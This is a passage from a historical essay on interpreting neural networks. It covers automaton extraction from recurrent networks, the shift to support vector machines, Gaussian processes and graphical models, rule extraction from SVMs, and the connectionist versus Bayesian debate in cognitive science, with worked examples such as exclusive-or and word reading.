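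In *Automated Abstraction of Dynamic Neural Systems for Natural Language Processing*, Jacobsson, Frank and Federici later applied a variant to a network trained to predict language.

### Queries instead of fixed cells

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017) revived this research with *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, which appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2018. They knew the earlier work, including Jacobsson's review. They objected that fixed cells could not scale from the eight hidden units of an early study to the hundreds or thousands in current networks, and that the user had to choose the cells before knowing whether they were fine enough.

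Their method uses L\*, the algorithm that Angluin published in 1987 and that Kolen had cited as a reason not to bother with networks. L\* learns an automaton by putting two kinds of question to a teacher, in this case the trained network. The first kind is whether a string belongs to the language, and the network's output gives the answer directly. L\* uses the answers to group strings by which continuations put them in the language. In the odd–even language, "1" and "10" belong to the same state because adding the same symbols to both always gives the same correct answer, while "1" and "11" belong to different states.

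The second kind of question is whether a proposed automaton is correct and, if not, on what string it fails. L\* can't get this answer from a network, so Weiss and colleagues built a second, rough automaton by dividing the space of hidden states into regions, starting with a single region that covers the whole space. The program explores both automata in parallel and, when they classify a string differently, runs the network on that string. If the proposed automaton is wrong, L\* uses the string as a counterexample to revise it. If the rough one is wrong, the program splits one of its regions in two, using a support vector machine to draw the boundary.

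Every state in the final automaton therefore exists because some real input required it. With fixed cells, badly placed boundaries can create states that the network doesn't need. However, the program uses the hidden units only to help find counterexamples and derives the states from the network's outputs, so the result reveals even less about individual units than the 1991 method did.

The method also helped find errors in networks, a use Jacobsson had hoped for. Weiss and colleagues extracted automata from networks that had scored 100% on both training and test data, and found that some of the networks had not learned the intended language. They used the automata to find strings that these networks got wrong.

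Other researchers began to supply the missing comparisons. Wang, Zhang, Giles and colleagues (2018) compared newer types of recurrent network with older ones in *A Comparative Study of Rule Extraction for Recurrent Neural Networks*. Ororbia, Xing, Giles and colleagues found that extraction from the older type was stable on a standard set of small languages that Masaru Tomita published in 1982. In *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, Merrill and Tsilivis (2022) obtained faithful automata for every language in that set by merging states, an approach that Alquezar and Sanfeliu had used in 1994.

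The Tomita languages were still a benchmark in 2025, when Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle used them for a first comparison in *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks*. Their method is for networks that take continuous numbers as input and therefore have an infinite alphabet. *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025) uses extraction as a scientific tool. For a network that tracks whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even, it treats each hidden state the network reaches as an automaton state and follows the transitions between them. Work from 2026 extends to other kinds of automata. *Learning of Tree Automata applied to Neural Language Acceptors* (2026) covers automata that read branching structures, and *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* (2026) covers automata that produce output as they read.

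### How far the objection has been met

CrySSMEx and L\* have largely answered the part about closeness, because both separate states according to what the network does next, the definition Kolen said extraction should follow. It is less clear why ordinary training so often produces clusters. Marzouk (2020), in *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines*, still treated clustering as a long-standing hypothesis that needed explaining.

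The claim that finite machines can't capture continuous systems doesn't apply to a network running on a computer, because the computer stores each number with limited precision. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (2025) notes that a recurrent network with $D$ hidden units, each stored in $k$ bits, is equivalent to a finite automaton with $2^{kD}$ states. For ten units of 32 bits each, that is about 2 × 10⁹⁶ states. So an exact automaton always exists, but it can be far too large to write down, and the practical question is whether a small one approximates the network well enough.

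No method can promise this for networks that don't robustly implement a small automaton. For some networks, Weiss and colleagues' process ran for a long time and produced more than 30,000 states, so they set a limit and kept the last automaton L\* had proposed. These automata still matched their networks well overall. But even when the two automata in their method agree completely, the network may differ from both on a string the program never tried.

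The extracted description also still depends on the type of machine the observer chooses. In 2021 Barbot and colleagues extracted context-free grammars from recurrent networks. These grammars can describe unlimited matching, which finite automata can't. Applying L\* to such a network produces a finite automaton, while applying their method produces a grammar. Both may agree with the network on every string tested so far, and researchers can tell which describes it better only by testing longer strings.

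## How kernel and probabilistic methods removed the hidden units

While a few researchers were refining ways to interpret recurrent networks, much of machine learning was moving to models with no learned hidden units. From the mid-1990s, support vector machines and Gaussian processes relied on a fixed measure of similarity between examples, and graphical models relied mostly on variables that a person had named in advance. Researchers didn't make this move to get models they could interpret. Support vector machines were about as opaque as neural networks, and by 2002 people were extracting rules from them too.

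### Neural networks fall out of favour

In 2000, the organisers of NIPS pointed out that having "neural networks" in a submission's title was negatively correlated with acceptance. Simard, Steinkraus and Platt (2003) recorded the remark in *Best Practices for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Visual Document Analysis*, and added that the correlation was positive for support vector machines, Bayesian networks and variational methods (a family of approximations for probabilistic models). They wrote that neural networks had been extremely popular in the early 1990s but had fallen out of favour over the previous five years.

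This evidence is second-hand, and Simard and colleagues give no figures. A correlation with titles also doesn't prove that reviewers disliked networks. Weaker papers may have used the term more often, and anyone who noticed the trend could describe the same work in other words. Still, other evidence points the same way. KDnuggets (2000) announced that year's NIPS workshops, which included one on kernel-based learning and another on software for Bayesian analysis. Papers on networks still appeared, though. "Boosting Neural Networks" is listed close to "Bounds on Error Expectation for Support Vector Machines" among the *Neural Computation* papers for 2000 at ML Anthology.

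Kernel and probabilistic methods were only just arriving when rule-extraction papers disappeared from the main machine learning venues after 1995. The methods therefore explain the later fall in the number of papers better than the earlier move to other venues.

Neural networks were still competitive on accuracy, at least on images. Simard and colleagues used MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits for training and 10,000 for testing. The best support vector machine they cite misclassified 0.6% of the test digits. Their convolutional network, which applies the same small set of weights at every position in an image, matched that rate when both methods trained on extra copies of the digits that had been shifted, stretched or slanted. With a new kind of distortion that imitated the wobble of a hand, the network's error fell to 0.4%, the best result they knew of. They blamed the slowdown in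 neural network research on a belief that training a network took "arcane black magic".

Their defence of networks barely depended on what the hidden units represented. They remark that the five features in the first layer came to look like detectors of edges, ink or intersections, but they don't describe the 50 features in the second layer or the 100 hidden units above it. They chose those numbers by testing which gave the best accuracy. So by 2003, even researchers arguing for networks could mention what hidden units represented only in passing.

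### A classifier with fixed features

A support vector machine (SVM) classifies a new input by comparing it with examples from its training data. Each training example $x_i$ has a label $y_i$, which is +1 or −1. The SVM computes

$$f(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i\, y_i\, K(x_i, x) + b$$

and answers +1 if the result is positive and −1 if it is negative. The kernel $K$ is a formula for the similarity of two inputs. Each example pushes the total towards its own class, by an amount that depends on its similarity to the new input and on its weight $\alpha_i$. Most examples usually end up with a weight of zero and drop out. The others are the support vectors, which lie on or near the boundary between the classes or on the wrong side of it.

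Training consists of finding the weights that maximise

$$\sum_i \alpha_i - \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i\sum_j \alpha_i \alpha_j\, y_i y_j\, K(x_i, x_j)$$

with no $\alpha_i$ below zero and $\sum_i \alpha_i y_i = 0$. This gives the boundary with the widest margin, meaning the greatest distance to the nearest examples on either side. (If the classes overlap, the user also sets an upper limit on each weight.) The problem is convex, which here means that the quantity to maximise has no lesser peaks where a program could get stuck. Backpropagation has no such guarantee. It starts from random weights and can finish with different hidden units each time, and the user has to choose a network size and a learning rate. SVM users had choices to make too, above all the kernel, but once they had made them there was one best answer and a program could find it.

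The drawback of an SVM is that it does not learn its features. The user fixes them by choosing a kernel, and training determines only how much each one counts. Training a neural network changes the features themselves, which had given researchers a reason to look at hidden units.

### Exclusive-or, solved both ways

The exclusive-or problem is small enough to work through by hand. There are two inputs, each −1 or +1, and the answer is "yes" (+1) when exactly one of them is +1. No weighted sum of the two inputs can separate the cases. Take the kernel

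$$K(x,z) = (1 + x_1z_1 + x_2z_2)^2$$

Each of the four examples has a similarity of (1 + 2)² = 9 with itself. Two examples have a similarity of (1 + 0)² = 1 if they differ in one input and (1 − 2)² = 1 if they differ in both. The four examples play equivalent roles, so they all get the same weight, α. The quantity to maximise is then 4α − 16α², which is greatest when α = 1/8. All four are therefore support vectors, and *b* is zero.

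Expanding the squares shows what the SVM has computed. Each kernel term contains a constant, $x_1$, $x_2$, $x_1^2$, $x_2^2$ and the product $x_1x_2$. When the four terms are added with their signs, everything cancels except the product:

$$f(x) = \tfrac{1}{8}(-8\,x_1x_2) = -x_1x_2$$

A network can solve the same problem with two hidden units. Suppose unit A turns on when $x_1 + x_2 + 1$ is positive, and unit B when $x_1 + x_2 - 1$ is positive. The output unit has a bias of −0.5 and receives +1 when A is on and −2 when B is on.

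| Inputs | Correct answer | SVM's $f(x)$ | Unit A | Unit B | Network's output total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1, −1 | no | −1 | off | off | −0.5 |
| −1, +1 | yes | +1 | on | off | +0.5 |
| +1, −1 | yes | +1 | on | off | +0.5 |
| +1, +1 | no | −1 | on | on | −1.5 |

Unit A detects that at least one input is +1, and B detects that both are, so the network's solution is "at least one, but not both". Training could also have produced a network in which one hidden unit detects the pair (+1, −1), the other detects (−1, +1), and the output turns on for either. Someone has to look inside the network to find out which solution it learned. The SVM doesn't need this inspection, because the product $x_1x_2$ was on its list of features before training, and training it again gives the same solution.

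A fixed list can still make a model easy to read. The symmetry network of 1986 needed weights in the ratio 1:2:4 to check whether six inputs formed a symmetrical row. An SVM with the squared kernel, trained on all 64 rows with inputs of −1 and +1, arrives at

$$f(x) = x_1x_6 + x_2x_5 + x_3x_4 - 2$$

Each product is +1 when two mirror inputs match and −1 when they differ, so the total is 1 for a symmetrical row and −1 or less for any other row. This is simpler than the network's solution, but only because products of two inputs happen to suit the problem.

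On realistic problems, the list of features is far too long to read. For MNIST's 784 pixels, a kernel that raises the sum to the fifth power instead of squaring it corresponds to about 2.5 trillion features. The popular Gaussian kernel, $K(x,z) = \exp(-\lVert x-z\rVert^2/2\sigma^2)$, corresponds to infinitely many. An SVM needs only the similarities, so it never computes the features and its user never sees them.

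### Networks of unlimited width

Bayesian work on neural networks also led away from hidden units. In this approach, a researcher starts with a probability distribution over all possible weights, called a prior, and uses the data to update it, rather than looking for one best set of weights. Radford Neal, then at the University of Toronto, argued in the mid-1990s that there was no reason to restrict such a network to a small number of hidden units, and worked out what happens as the number grows without limit.

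Williams, in *Computing with infinite networks* (1996), gives the argument for a network with one hidden layer of $H$ units. Its output is

$$f(x) = b + \sum_{j=1}^{H} v_j\, h_j(x)$$

where $h_j(x)$ is the activity of hidden unit $j$ and $v_j$ is its weight to the output. Suppose that every $v_j$ is drawn independently from a distribution with mean zero and variance $\omega^2/H$, so that the total stays the same size as the network gets wider. Averaging over all possible weights then gives the covariance of the outputs for two inputs, $x$ and $x'$, a measure of how strongly they vary together:

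$$K(x,x') = \sigma_b^2 + \omega^2\, \mathbb{E}\big[h(x)\,h(x')\big]$$

Here $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance of the bias, and the average on the right is over the possible input weights of a single hidden unit. $H$ has cancelled out. By the central limit theorem, a sum of many small independent terms approaches a normal distribution, so as $H$ grows, the network's outputs for any set of inputs approach a joint normal distribution. A distribution over functions with this property is a *Gaussian process*, and its mean and $K$ specify it completely.

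Individual hidden units stop mattering as their number grows. In a layer of 10 units, each contributes a tenth of the variance that comes from the layer, but in a layer of 10,000 each contributes only a ten-thousandth, and removing one makes almost no difference. *Deep Neural Networks with Dependent Weights* (Lee, Ayed and colleagues, 2022) quotes Neal's conclusion that with Gaussian priors the individual contributions are "all negligible", so the units do not represent hidden features of the data.

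Neal had shown that the limit exists but not how to calculate $K$. Williams derived it for two kinds of hidden unit. For the kind with an S-shaped response, the average in the formula is roughly $1 - 2\theta/\pi$ when the inputs are large enough, where $\theta$ is the angle between the two inputs. This average is 1 for inputs in the same direction, 0 for inputs at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. The prediction for a new input is a weighted sum of its similarities to the training examples, much as in an SVM, and the hidden units do not appear in it.

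For an infinite network with the settings of the prior held fixed, standard matrix operations give the exact prediction, in time proportional to the cube of the number of training examples. A large finite network required a long random simulation, and researchers could not be sure when to stop it. Williams concluded that infinite networks may be easier to compute with than finite ones. In some small experiments with a single input, a finite network usually needed hundreds of hidden units to match the infinite one, though sometimes 10 were enough.

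David MacKay gave a tutorial on Gaussian processes at NIPS in 1997. The Gaussian Processes Web Site lists the tutorial's subtitle as "a replacement for supervised neural networks?" MacKay asked whether researchers were throwing away something valuable. People had hoped that networks would discover features in data, while a Gaussian process with a fixed kernel only smooths, predicting similar outputs for inputs that the kernel treats as similar. If smoothing did as well, either the networks hadn't been discovering many features or the test problems didn't require them to.

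Neal's result concerns untrained networks with random, independent weights, in the limit of infinite width. It doesn't show that the units for nationality or generation in the trained family-tree network are negligible. Lee and colleagues also point out that in the Gaussian limit a network's outputs become independent of one another. In an ordinary network, outputs that share hidden units can benefit from features learned by training on the other outputs, which is one of the main reasons to want learned features.

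The choice of prior matters too. In *Beyond Gaussian Processes*, Der and Lee (2005) analysed priors that allow occasional very large weights, for which the infinite-width limit isn't Gaussian. Lee and colleagues later studied networks in which each hidden unit has its own random scale. In one of their examples, each unit in a layer of $H$ units is active with probability $2/H$, so an average of two are active however wide the layer is. Some units then keep a noticeable influence, and Lee and colleagues interpret them as representing important hidden features. The most convenient assumptions, rather than infinite width itself, therefore ruled out hidden features.

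Some Gaussian process researchers reintroduced learned features. The kernel usually depends on a distance between inputs, and in 1999 Vivarelli and Williams used the training data to determine how to measure that distance, with the formula $(x-x')^{\mathsf T} W (x-x')$. If each input has two components and every entry of the learned matrix $W$ is 1, the formula gives the square of the difference between $x_1 + x_2$ and $x'_1 + x'_2$. The model then treats the inputs (1, 3) and (3, 1) as identical, so it has in effect learned that only the sum matters. Vivarelli and Williams called such combinations of components hidden features, and researchers can read them from $W$.

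More often, interpretation meant ranking the inputs. In *Gaussian Processes for Regression* (1996), Williams and Rasmussen gave each input its own adjustable scale, which shows how far that input must change before the prediction changes much. In his doctoral thesis that year, Rasmussen described the ease of interpreting these settings as an advantage of the method. In 1999 Tony Plate showed how to restrict a Gaussian process step by step until each input had a separate effect that could be plotted, and how to measure the resulting loss of accuracy. Like the measures that ecologists used on networks, these methods showed which variables mattered, but not how a model represented its task internally.

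### Models whose variables have names

Graphical models, the other group of methods that did well at NIPS in 2000, made hidden-unit analysis look unnecessary. A *graphical model* is a probabilistic model drawn as a diagram. Each node is a variable, and the links show which variables depend directly on which. In a Bayesian network, the best-known kind, the links are arrows. The designer usually names the variables and often draws the arrows, and the probabilities come from the data.

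Suppose a model has an arrow from "flu" to "fever". In this model, 5% of patients have flu, 90% of those with flu have a fever, and 10% of the others do. Among 1,000 patients, 45 have both flu and a fever, and 95 have a fever without flu. The probability that a patient with a fever has flu is therefore 45/140, or 32%. A doctor can follow this calculation and object to any of the three percentages, but no one could object in the same way to a weight of 14.2 in the symmetry network without first working out what its hidden unit did.

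That difference appealed to people who cared about explanation. Diederich (2008), in *Rule Extraction from Support Vector Machines*, follows the philosophers Thagard and Litt in listing Bayesian networks among the main ways to model explanation. The list also includes neural networks, but notes that they only simulate the thinking involved and aren't a theory of explanation by themselves. The appeal of explicit assumptions also counted against SVMs. Holden (2017), in the Cambridge lecture notes *Machine Learning and Bayesian Inference*, credits SVMs with state-of-the-art performance but warns that nothing in them is "keeping you honest" about the assumptions behind them. Bayesian models of the mind appealed to cognitive scientists for similar reasons.

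A graphical model is readable only to the extent that its variables have agreed meanings, and many such models include hidden variables that no one has named. A topic model, for example, sorts the words in a collection of documents into topics, which are only numbered until someone reads the most probable words in each and chooses a label. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams interpreted the hidden units of the family-tree network in a similar way. Boltzmann machines, a type of neural network from the 1980s, are themselves graphical models with unnamed hidden units. Probabilistic models therefore still needed interpreting unless the designer had named every variable, and the examples in which everything was named were the ones that made graphical models look transparent.

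### Extracting rules from the replacement

Opacity does not easily explain why researchers replaced networks with SVMs, which are also hard to interpret. Diederich writes that networks have considerable difficulty producing explanations and that the situation "is no different" for SVMs, which encode what they have learned in support vectors and numerical parameters that people can't interpret. An SVM does identify the training examples that determine its boundary, and an example can sometimes serve as an explanation. But a list of several thousand support vectors with their weights is no easier to understand than a table of connection weights.

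People who needed explanations therefore had to start over with support vector machines. In 2002 Núñez, Angulo and Català published a method that clusters the data to find typical points, or prototypes, for each class. It combines these with the support vectors to mark out regions of the input space that belong to one class, then turns the regions into if-then rules. Lee Giles had predicted such work at the IJCNN panel two years earlier.

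The clearest link between the two efforts is Diederich, who co-wrote the 1995 survey and in 2008 found nearly all the motives it listed relevant to SVMs. These motives included explaining decisions to users, checking software for safety-critical work such as air traffic control, and discovering relationships in data. The possible exception was supplying knowledge to expert systems, which reason from hand-written rules and had been fashionable in the 1980s.

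Diederich also kept the survey's categories, including "decompositional", which had originally referred to methods that described hidden units one by one. He reports that most work on SVMs was decompositional, but since an SVM has no hidden units, the term now covered methods that used its other internal parts, such as its support vectors.

The pedagogical approach needed no adjustment for SVMs. In 2005 Barakat and Diederich trained an SVM on one part of the data, ran it on another part, and replaced the correct answers in that second part with the SVM's answers. They then trained a decision tree on the result and read off its rules. This resembles TREPAN, but without the made-up inputs. Diederich calls the procedure "trivial", especially when there are few input features, and complains that most studies of SVMs used such data. SVMs were designed for inputs with thousands of features, such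 as text and images, so success on small benchmarks was weak evidence that the procedure would work on those inputs.

Diederich's own case study shows how much harder text was. He and his colleagues trained SVMs on 914 business news articles from the Persian Gulf to recognise an article's author, topic or emotional tone. The decision-tree program could not handle the full vocabulary efficiently, so they gave it only the first 200 words on their list. For one author, it produced seven rules that used nine of those words. One rule assigns an article to the author if the score for "market" is at most 0.075 and the score for "number" is above 0.1. The tree disagreed with the SVM on 2.3% of the articles it had learned from. For one topic, it disagreed on 5.0%, and one rule had 11 conditions, including low scores for "oil", "jordan" and "long". Diederich noted that such rules are hard to understand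 because they take words out of context.

In cross-validation, which tests a model on cases left out of its training, the tree for emotional tone disagreed with the SVM on 13.3% of articles. A program that always answered "other" would have disagreed on only 6.7%, because the SVM had assigned just 8 of the 120 articles to the emotion in question. The tree missed nearly all of those eight. Two of its four rules together cover every possible article, one for scores of "estat" (from "estate") up to 0.032 and one for higher scores, and both give the answer "other".

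The author rules contain words such as "market", "price" and "product", because the researchers had removed common words like "the" before training. Diederich warns that an SVM meant to identify authors may instead be detecting the topics they prefer, and these rules are what we would expect if it were. That would be the same kind of mistake as steering by the grass at the roadside, and a user would have as much reason to want to know about it in an SVM as in a network.

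## Why cognitive scientists lost interest in opening networks

Psychologists had little reason to replace neural networks with support vector machines, because they wanted models of how people think and cared less about accurate classification. The main rival to neural networks in their field was the Bayesian model, whose assumptions are explicit. Even before Bayesian models became popular, critics argued that a network nobody understands can't explain anything about the mind. This criticism gave psychologists reason to study hidden units more closely, and for some years they did. The results were hard to interpret, and defenders of connectionism increasingly based their theories on general principles that didn't depend on what particular hidden units did. Connectionist modelling continued well into the 2000s.

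### Turning a simulation into a theory

Psychologists were simulating theories on computers long before backpropagation. Coltheart's *Connectionist Modelling and Cognitive Psychology*, an undated commentary apparently from about 1993, describes two benefits. If a program based on a theory can do a task, people could in principle do it the same way, so the theory is at least a candidate. Writing the program also makes the theorist settle details the theory had left open.

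Both benefits depend on having the theory before the network. With backpropagation, the psychologist gets a working network first and then has to find out how it does the task. Coltheart distinguished the *network architecture*, meaning the layers and connections that the modeller chose, from the *functional architecture*, meaning how the trained network does the task. Psychologists wanted to know the functional architecture, and hidden-unit analysis was a way to find it.

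Goldsmith (1998), in *Connectionist Modeling and Theorizing*, defined the purpose of studying a network's internal representations more narrowly. Psychologists studied them only to learn how they contributed to the behaviour the model was supposed to explain, such as the mistakes people make when they read.

### McCloskey's argument and Seidenberg's reply

McCloskey (1991), in *Networks and Theories*, argued that connectionist networks are neither theories nor simulations of theories, although they may help researchers to develop theories. One of the models at issue was Seidenberg and McClelland's 1989 network for reading aloud. *Understanding Normal and Impaired Word Reading* (Plaut, McClelland and colleagues, 1996) summarises and rejects the critics' objection that this model, though impressive, had not extended anyone's understanding of reading, because its workings were too complex to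 understand. The critics made the same objection to connectionist networks in general.

*Scientific Models, Connectionist Networks, and Cognitive Science* (Green, 2001) gives the example of a hypothetical historian who trains a network on the political and economic conditions before many past uprisings. The network correctly gives the outcome of each one, but if no one can say why it works, the historian still has no theory of revolution. By the same reasoning, a network that reads aloud as people do isn't yet a theory of reading.

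According to Green, McCloskey suggested treating networks like laboratory animals. Researchers could do experiments on them that would be impossible or unethical on people, and would know exactly how each network was built. Green objected that rats share much of their physiology and evolutionary history with humans, which justifies applying results from one to the other, but networks have no comparable connection to people. This is a fair objection, but researchers can look for similarities. If a damaged network makes the same odd mistakes as patients with brain damage, that is at least some evidence the two work in similar ways.

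McCloskey's argument was a reason to do more hidden-unit analysis. If a network has no explanatory value until someone understands it, then understanding it is the most useful thing a psychologist can do. The argument would be a reason to avoid analysis only if analysis were hopeless. Green came close to saying it was, calling the units and connections of such networks "strictly speaking, uninterpretable". The symmetry network of 1986 shows that this is wrong as a general claim. Goldsmith, replying to an earlier article by Green, cited ten publications that had examined the inside of networks, including one from 1995 in which Berkeley and colleagues reported "interpretable bands" in the activity of hidden units. But Goldsmith admitted there was much more to do.

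Mark Seidenberg replied to McCloskey in 1993 that the theory was separate from the network. As Goldsmith explains, Seidenberg distinguished *descriptive* theories, which organise the results of particular experiments, from *explanatory* ones, which use a few concepts that researchers have independent reasons to accept. A connectionist explanation of reading would combine general principles of how networks learn with facts about the task, such as how English spelling works. Seidenberg and McClelland's 1989 model came with claims of this kind, including that the mind has no separate stored entry for each word and that a single process pronounces regular, irregular and made-up words. They had stated some of their claims before building the model and discovered others while working with it.

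This reply shows that the modellers did have a theory, but not that the trained network worked as the theory described. A network with one hidden layer might have divided itself into two parts that did different jobs. No general principle of learning rules that out, so someone had to examine the trained network to find out.

### One route or two?

Reading English aloud is a useful test because most words are regular, like MINT, but some are exceptions, like PINT. Skilled readers can pronounce both, along with made-up words such as MAVE. Coltheart was a leading supporter of the *dual-route* theory, in which people read exceptions by looking up whole words in a mental dictionary and read made-up words by applying spelling rules. He had claimed that no single procedure could read both exceptions and made-up words accurately.

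The 1989 network could read regular words and exceptions but was much worse than people at reading made-up words. This was awkward for its designers, Seidenberg and McClelland, because a network that had in effect memorised a dictionary and learned no rules would be expected to have the same weakness. They suspected that the problem came from how they had coded letters and sounds, or from training the network on too few words.

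In *Generalization with Componential Attractors*, Plaut and McClelland (1993) tried a better code. Their network had 108 input units for letters and letter groups such as TH, 100 hidden units, and 57 output units for speech sounds, with 23,203 connections. Some connections carried activity backwards and sideways, so the network's activity changed gradually until it settled into a stable pattern, known as an *attractor*. After training on 2,998 one-syllable words, it mispronounced only 10. Like people, it took longer over exceptions than over regular words.

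The network also read made-up words about as well as people did. On one list, it gave the regular pronunciation 88.8% of the time, and people 88.6%. On another list, of words derived from exceptions, such as HEAF from DEAF, the figures were 69.8% for the network and 78.3% for people. But it's not obvious what counts as an error. GROOK could rhyme with "spook", because OO usually has that sound, or with "took", because OOK nearly always does. When Plaut and McClelland accepted any pronunciation found in real words with the same ending, only 4.7% of the network's answers were wrong, compared with 4.1% of people's.

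These results refuted the claim that a single network couldn't do the task. They didn't explain how it managed. Why didn't MAVE settle into the attractor for GAVE or MOVE? To find out, Plaut and McClelland took words that the network read correctly and gradually turned down the activity of one group of letters until part of the pronunciation went wrong. They recorded the level at which this happened. A level of 1 means that the sound requires those letters at full strength, and 0 means that it doesn't depend on them at all. These are the average levels for the vowel sound:

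| Letters turned down | Regular words | Exception words |
|---|---|---|
| Opening consonants | 0.000 | 0.433 |
| Vowel | 0.439 | 0.492 |
| Letters after the vowel | 0.031 | 0.428 |

In regular words, the vowel sound depended almost entirely on the vowel letters. The network could therefore combine the opening of one word with the rest of another, which is how it read MAVE. In exception words, the vowel sound depended on the whole word. This makes sense for PINT, since only the P distinguishes it from MINT.

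The analysis explained a good deal about the network's behaviour, but it used only inputs and outputs. Plaut and McClelland pointed out that it gave little insight into how the hidden units produced the result. One possibility, which would have fit the dual-route theory, was that the network had split into two sub-networks, one for exceptions and one for everything else. According to Coltheart, Plaut and McClelland looked for hidden units that served only to read exceptions and found no evidence of any.

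Coltheart was not convinced, because the training words included about 700 exceptions and the network had only 100 hidden units. It could not have given each exception its own unit, and a larger network might have found a different solution. This is true, but the network could still have reserved a group of hidden units for all the exceptions together, so the result is some evidence against two separate routes, at least in this network.

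Coltheart's other objections are harder to answer. A task may have several solutions, and the one that training finds may depend on the random starting weights and the number of hidden units, which are arbitrary choices. Modellers also usually start with small weights, which may prevent training from finding some solutions. People presumably use one particular solution, and there is no reason to expect training to find it. So even a complete account of the hidden units would give a psychologist only a hypothesis about human readers, which experiments on people would still have to test. Coltheart therefore supported only networks that the psychologist wires by hand to express an existing theory, and these need no hidden-unit analysis.

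### From hidden units to attractors

Connectionists mostly kept training networks but began to explain them differently. In 1993 David Plaut and Tim Shallice studied networks that imitated deep dyslexia, a reading disorder in which people with brain damage confuse words both with similar-looking words and with words of related meaning. An earlier network had produced this mixture of errors after its designers damaged it. Plaut and Shallice varied the number of units, the layers, the connections and the training procedure, but as Goldsmith recounts, the mixture of errors was "surprisingly insensitive" to these details. The networks had all formed attractors for the meanings of words.

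This finding answers part of McCloskey's objection without labelling any hidden units. Because it holds for a whole family of networks, it is also less likely to be an accident of one training run than a unit-by-unit reading of a single network. Goldsmith concluded more generally that connectionist explanations are built from descriptions of how a network behaves as a whole, such as its attractors, and not from units and weights.

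Plaut and colleagues took a similar approach to normal reading in 1996. They rejected McCloskey's conclusion but agreed that connectionists needed to work out their principles more fully, and acknowledged that the 1989 work had paid little attention to this. Alongside new simulations, they analysed a simpler system mathematically to show how reading speed depends on how common a word is and how well its pronunciation agrees with that of similarly spelled words. Connectionists were still trying to understand their networks, but they could now do so without saying what each hidden unit did.

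### Models that state their assumptions

Bayesian models of cognition treat learning and reasoning as inference from incomplete evidence. Perfors (2012) wrote that their popularity had raised many questions about their usefulness. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science lists studies from 2000 onwards that apply them to word learning, motor control, intuitive physics and many other subjects.

The modeller begins by listing the hypotheses $h$ that a learner might consider and giving each a prior probability $p(h)$. The *likelihood* $p(d\mid h)$ is the probability of the data $d$ if that hypothesis is true. Bayes' rule then gives the learner's new degree of belief:

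$$p(h\mid d) = \frac{p(d\mid h)\,p(h)}{\sum_{h'} p(d\mid h')\,p(h')}$$

Suppose a child hears an adult call a Dalmatian a "dax". The word might mean Dalmatians, of which the child knows 10, or dogs in general, of which the child knows 100. The child starts out 90% sure that it means dogs. If the adult picks an example at random from everything the word covers, the chance of picking this particular Dalmatian is 1/10 if "dax" means Dalmatian and 1/100 if it means dog. Multiplying each meaning's starting probability by this chance gives 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 for Dalmatian and 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 for dog, so the probability that "dax" means Dalmatian rises from 10% to 53%. After three Dalmatian examples, it is over 99%.

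The result depends on how the adult chose the examples. If the adult was naming whatever animals walked past, three Dalmatians would fit both meanings equally well and the probability would stay at 10%. Griffiths, Chater and colleagues (2010), in *Probabilistic models of cognition*, report that preschool children and even infants generalise more narrowly when someone has deliberately chosen the examples.

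As in the flu example, a critic can dispute any number in this calculation. Griffiths and colleagues used the same openness to study how people represent knowledge. In one experiment, people learned that horses, cows and dolphins had a certain property, and judged how likely it was that all mammals had it. A model that arranged the animals in a family tree predicted people's answers better than one that placed them on a two-dimensional map. The map model did better when people judged whether an artefact found near Houston, Durham and Orlando would turn up near all major American cities.

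A connectionist would have trained a network on facts about animals and then examined its hidden units to find out how it had organised them. The Bayesian modeller specifies two forms of organisation in advance and compares their predictions with people's answers. Both are asking how knowledge is represented, but only the connectionist has to open the model to answer. This was a stronger reason for psychologists to stop analysing hidden units than anything that support vector machines offered engineers, because it gave them another way to pursue the question they cared about. (It works only if a good answer is among the forms that the modeller thought to include.)

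### The exchange of 2010

In 2010, *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* published companion articles by the two camps. Griffiths and colleagues argued for the Bayesian approach. *Letting structure emerge*, by McClelland, Botvinick and colleagues, defended connectionism together with *dynamical systems* models, which describe how a system's state changes over time.

The two sides disagreed about where to begin. The neuroscientist David Marr had distinguished three levels for studying an information-processing system: the problem it solves, the steps and representations it uses, and the physical machinery that carries them out. Griffiths and colleagues wanted to start with the problem, work out the ideal solution, and then ask how the mind and brain approximate it. They argued that connectionists commit too early to one kind of machinery, even though the details of real neurons are either unknown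 or missing from most models.

Their strongest point, close to McCloskey's, was that a simulation may solve a cognitive problem without anyone knowing how or why it succeeds. They called connectionist networks "opaque" and argued that this makes mistakes hard to correct. A modeller can change a wrong assumption and see what follows more easily in a probabilistic model than in a network with thousands of weights. They also pointed out that people can learn from a single remark. A child who hears that dolphins are mammals may revise many beliefs about dolphins at once, while a network cannot easily reorganise itself in response to a sentence.

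McClelland and colleagues answered that a model can be easy to understand and still be wrong. A Bayesian model chooses among structures that the modeller has supplied, and real knowledge may fit none of them. A family tree of animals puts birds, fish and mammals on separate branches, yet predators on all three share some properties, and so do their prey. Similarly, "softly" has almost no "t" sound but "swiftly" has more of one, so a model that treats "t" as either present or absent starts from a false description.

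They also gave evidence that people may not be choosing among hypotheses at all. If an infant of 8 to 10 months repeatedly finds a toy at place A and then sees someone hide it at place B, the infant often still reaches for A. The traditional explanation is that the infant doesn't yet believe that objects exist independently of its own actions. But infants can make the same error when there is no toy, and stop making it if someone changes the infant's posture before the last trial. A model of how the brain plans reaching movements predicted both results, which are hard to explain by beliefs about objects.

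This is good evidence against the traditional explanation but weaker evidence against Bayesian models, since McClelland and colleagues acknowledged that Bayesian researchers had not specifically studied the task. The reaching model, the best example of the value of studying mechanisms, was also as easy to interpret as the competing Bayesian models. It did not need hidden-unit analysis because its designers had defined its units to stand for directions of reach.

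Another of their examples shows more directly what connectionist mechanisms could contribute. Networks with distributed representations tend to lose old knowledge when they quickly learn something that conflicts with it. This weakness led McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly to propose in 1995 that the brain has two memory systems, a fast-learning hippocampus and a slow-learning neocortex. A model that describes only the ideal solution would have given them no reason to propose this. But they got the idea from observing how networks learn and forget, which required no account of individual hidden units.

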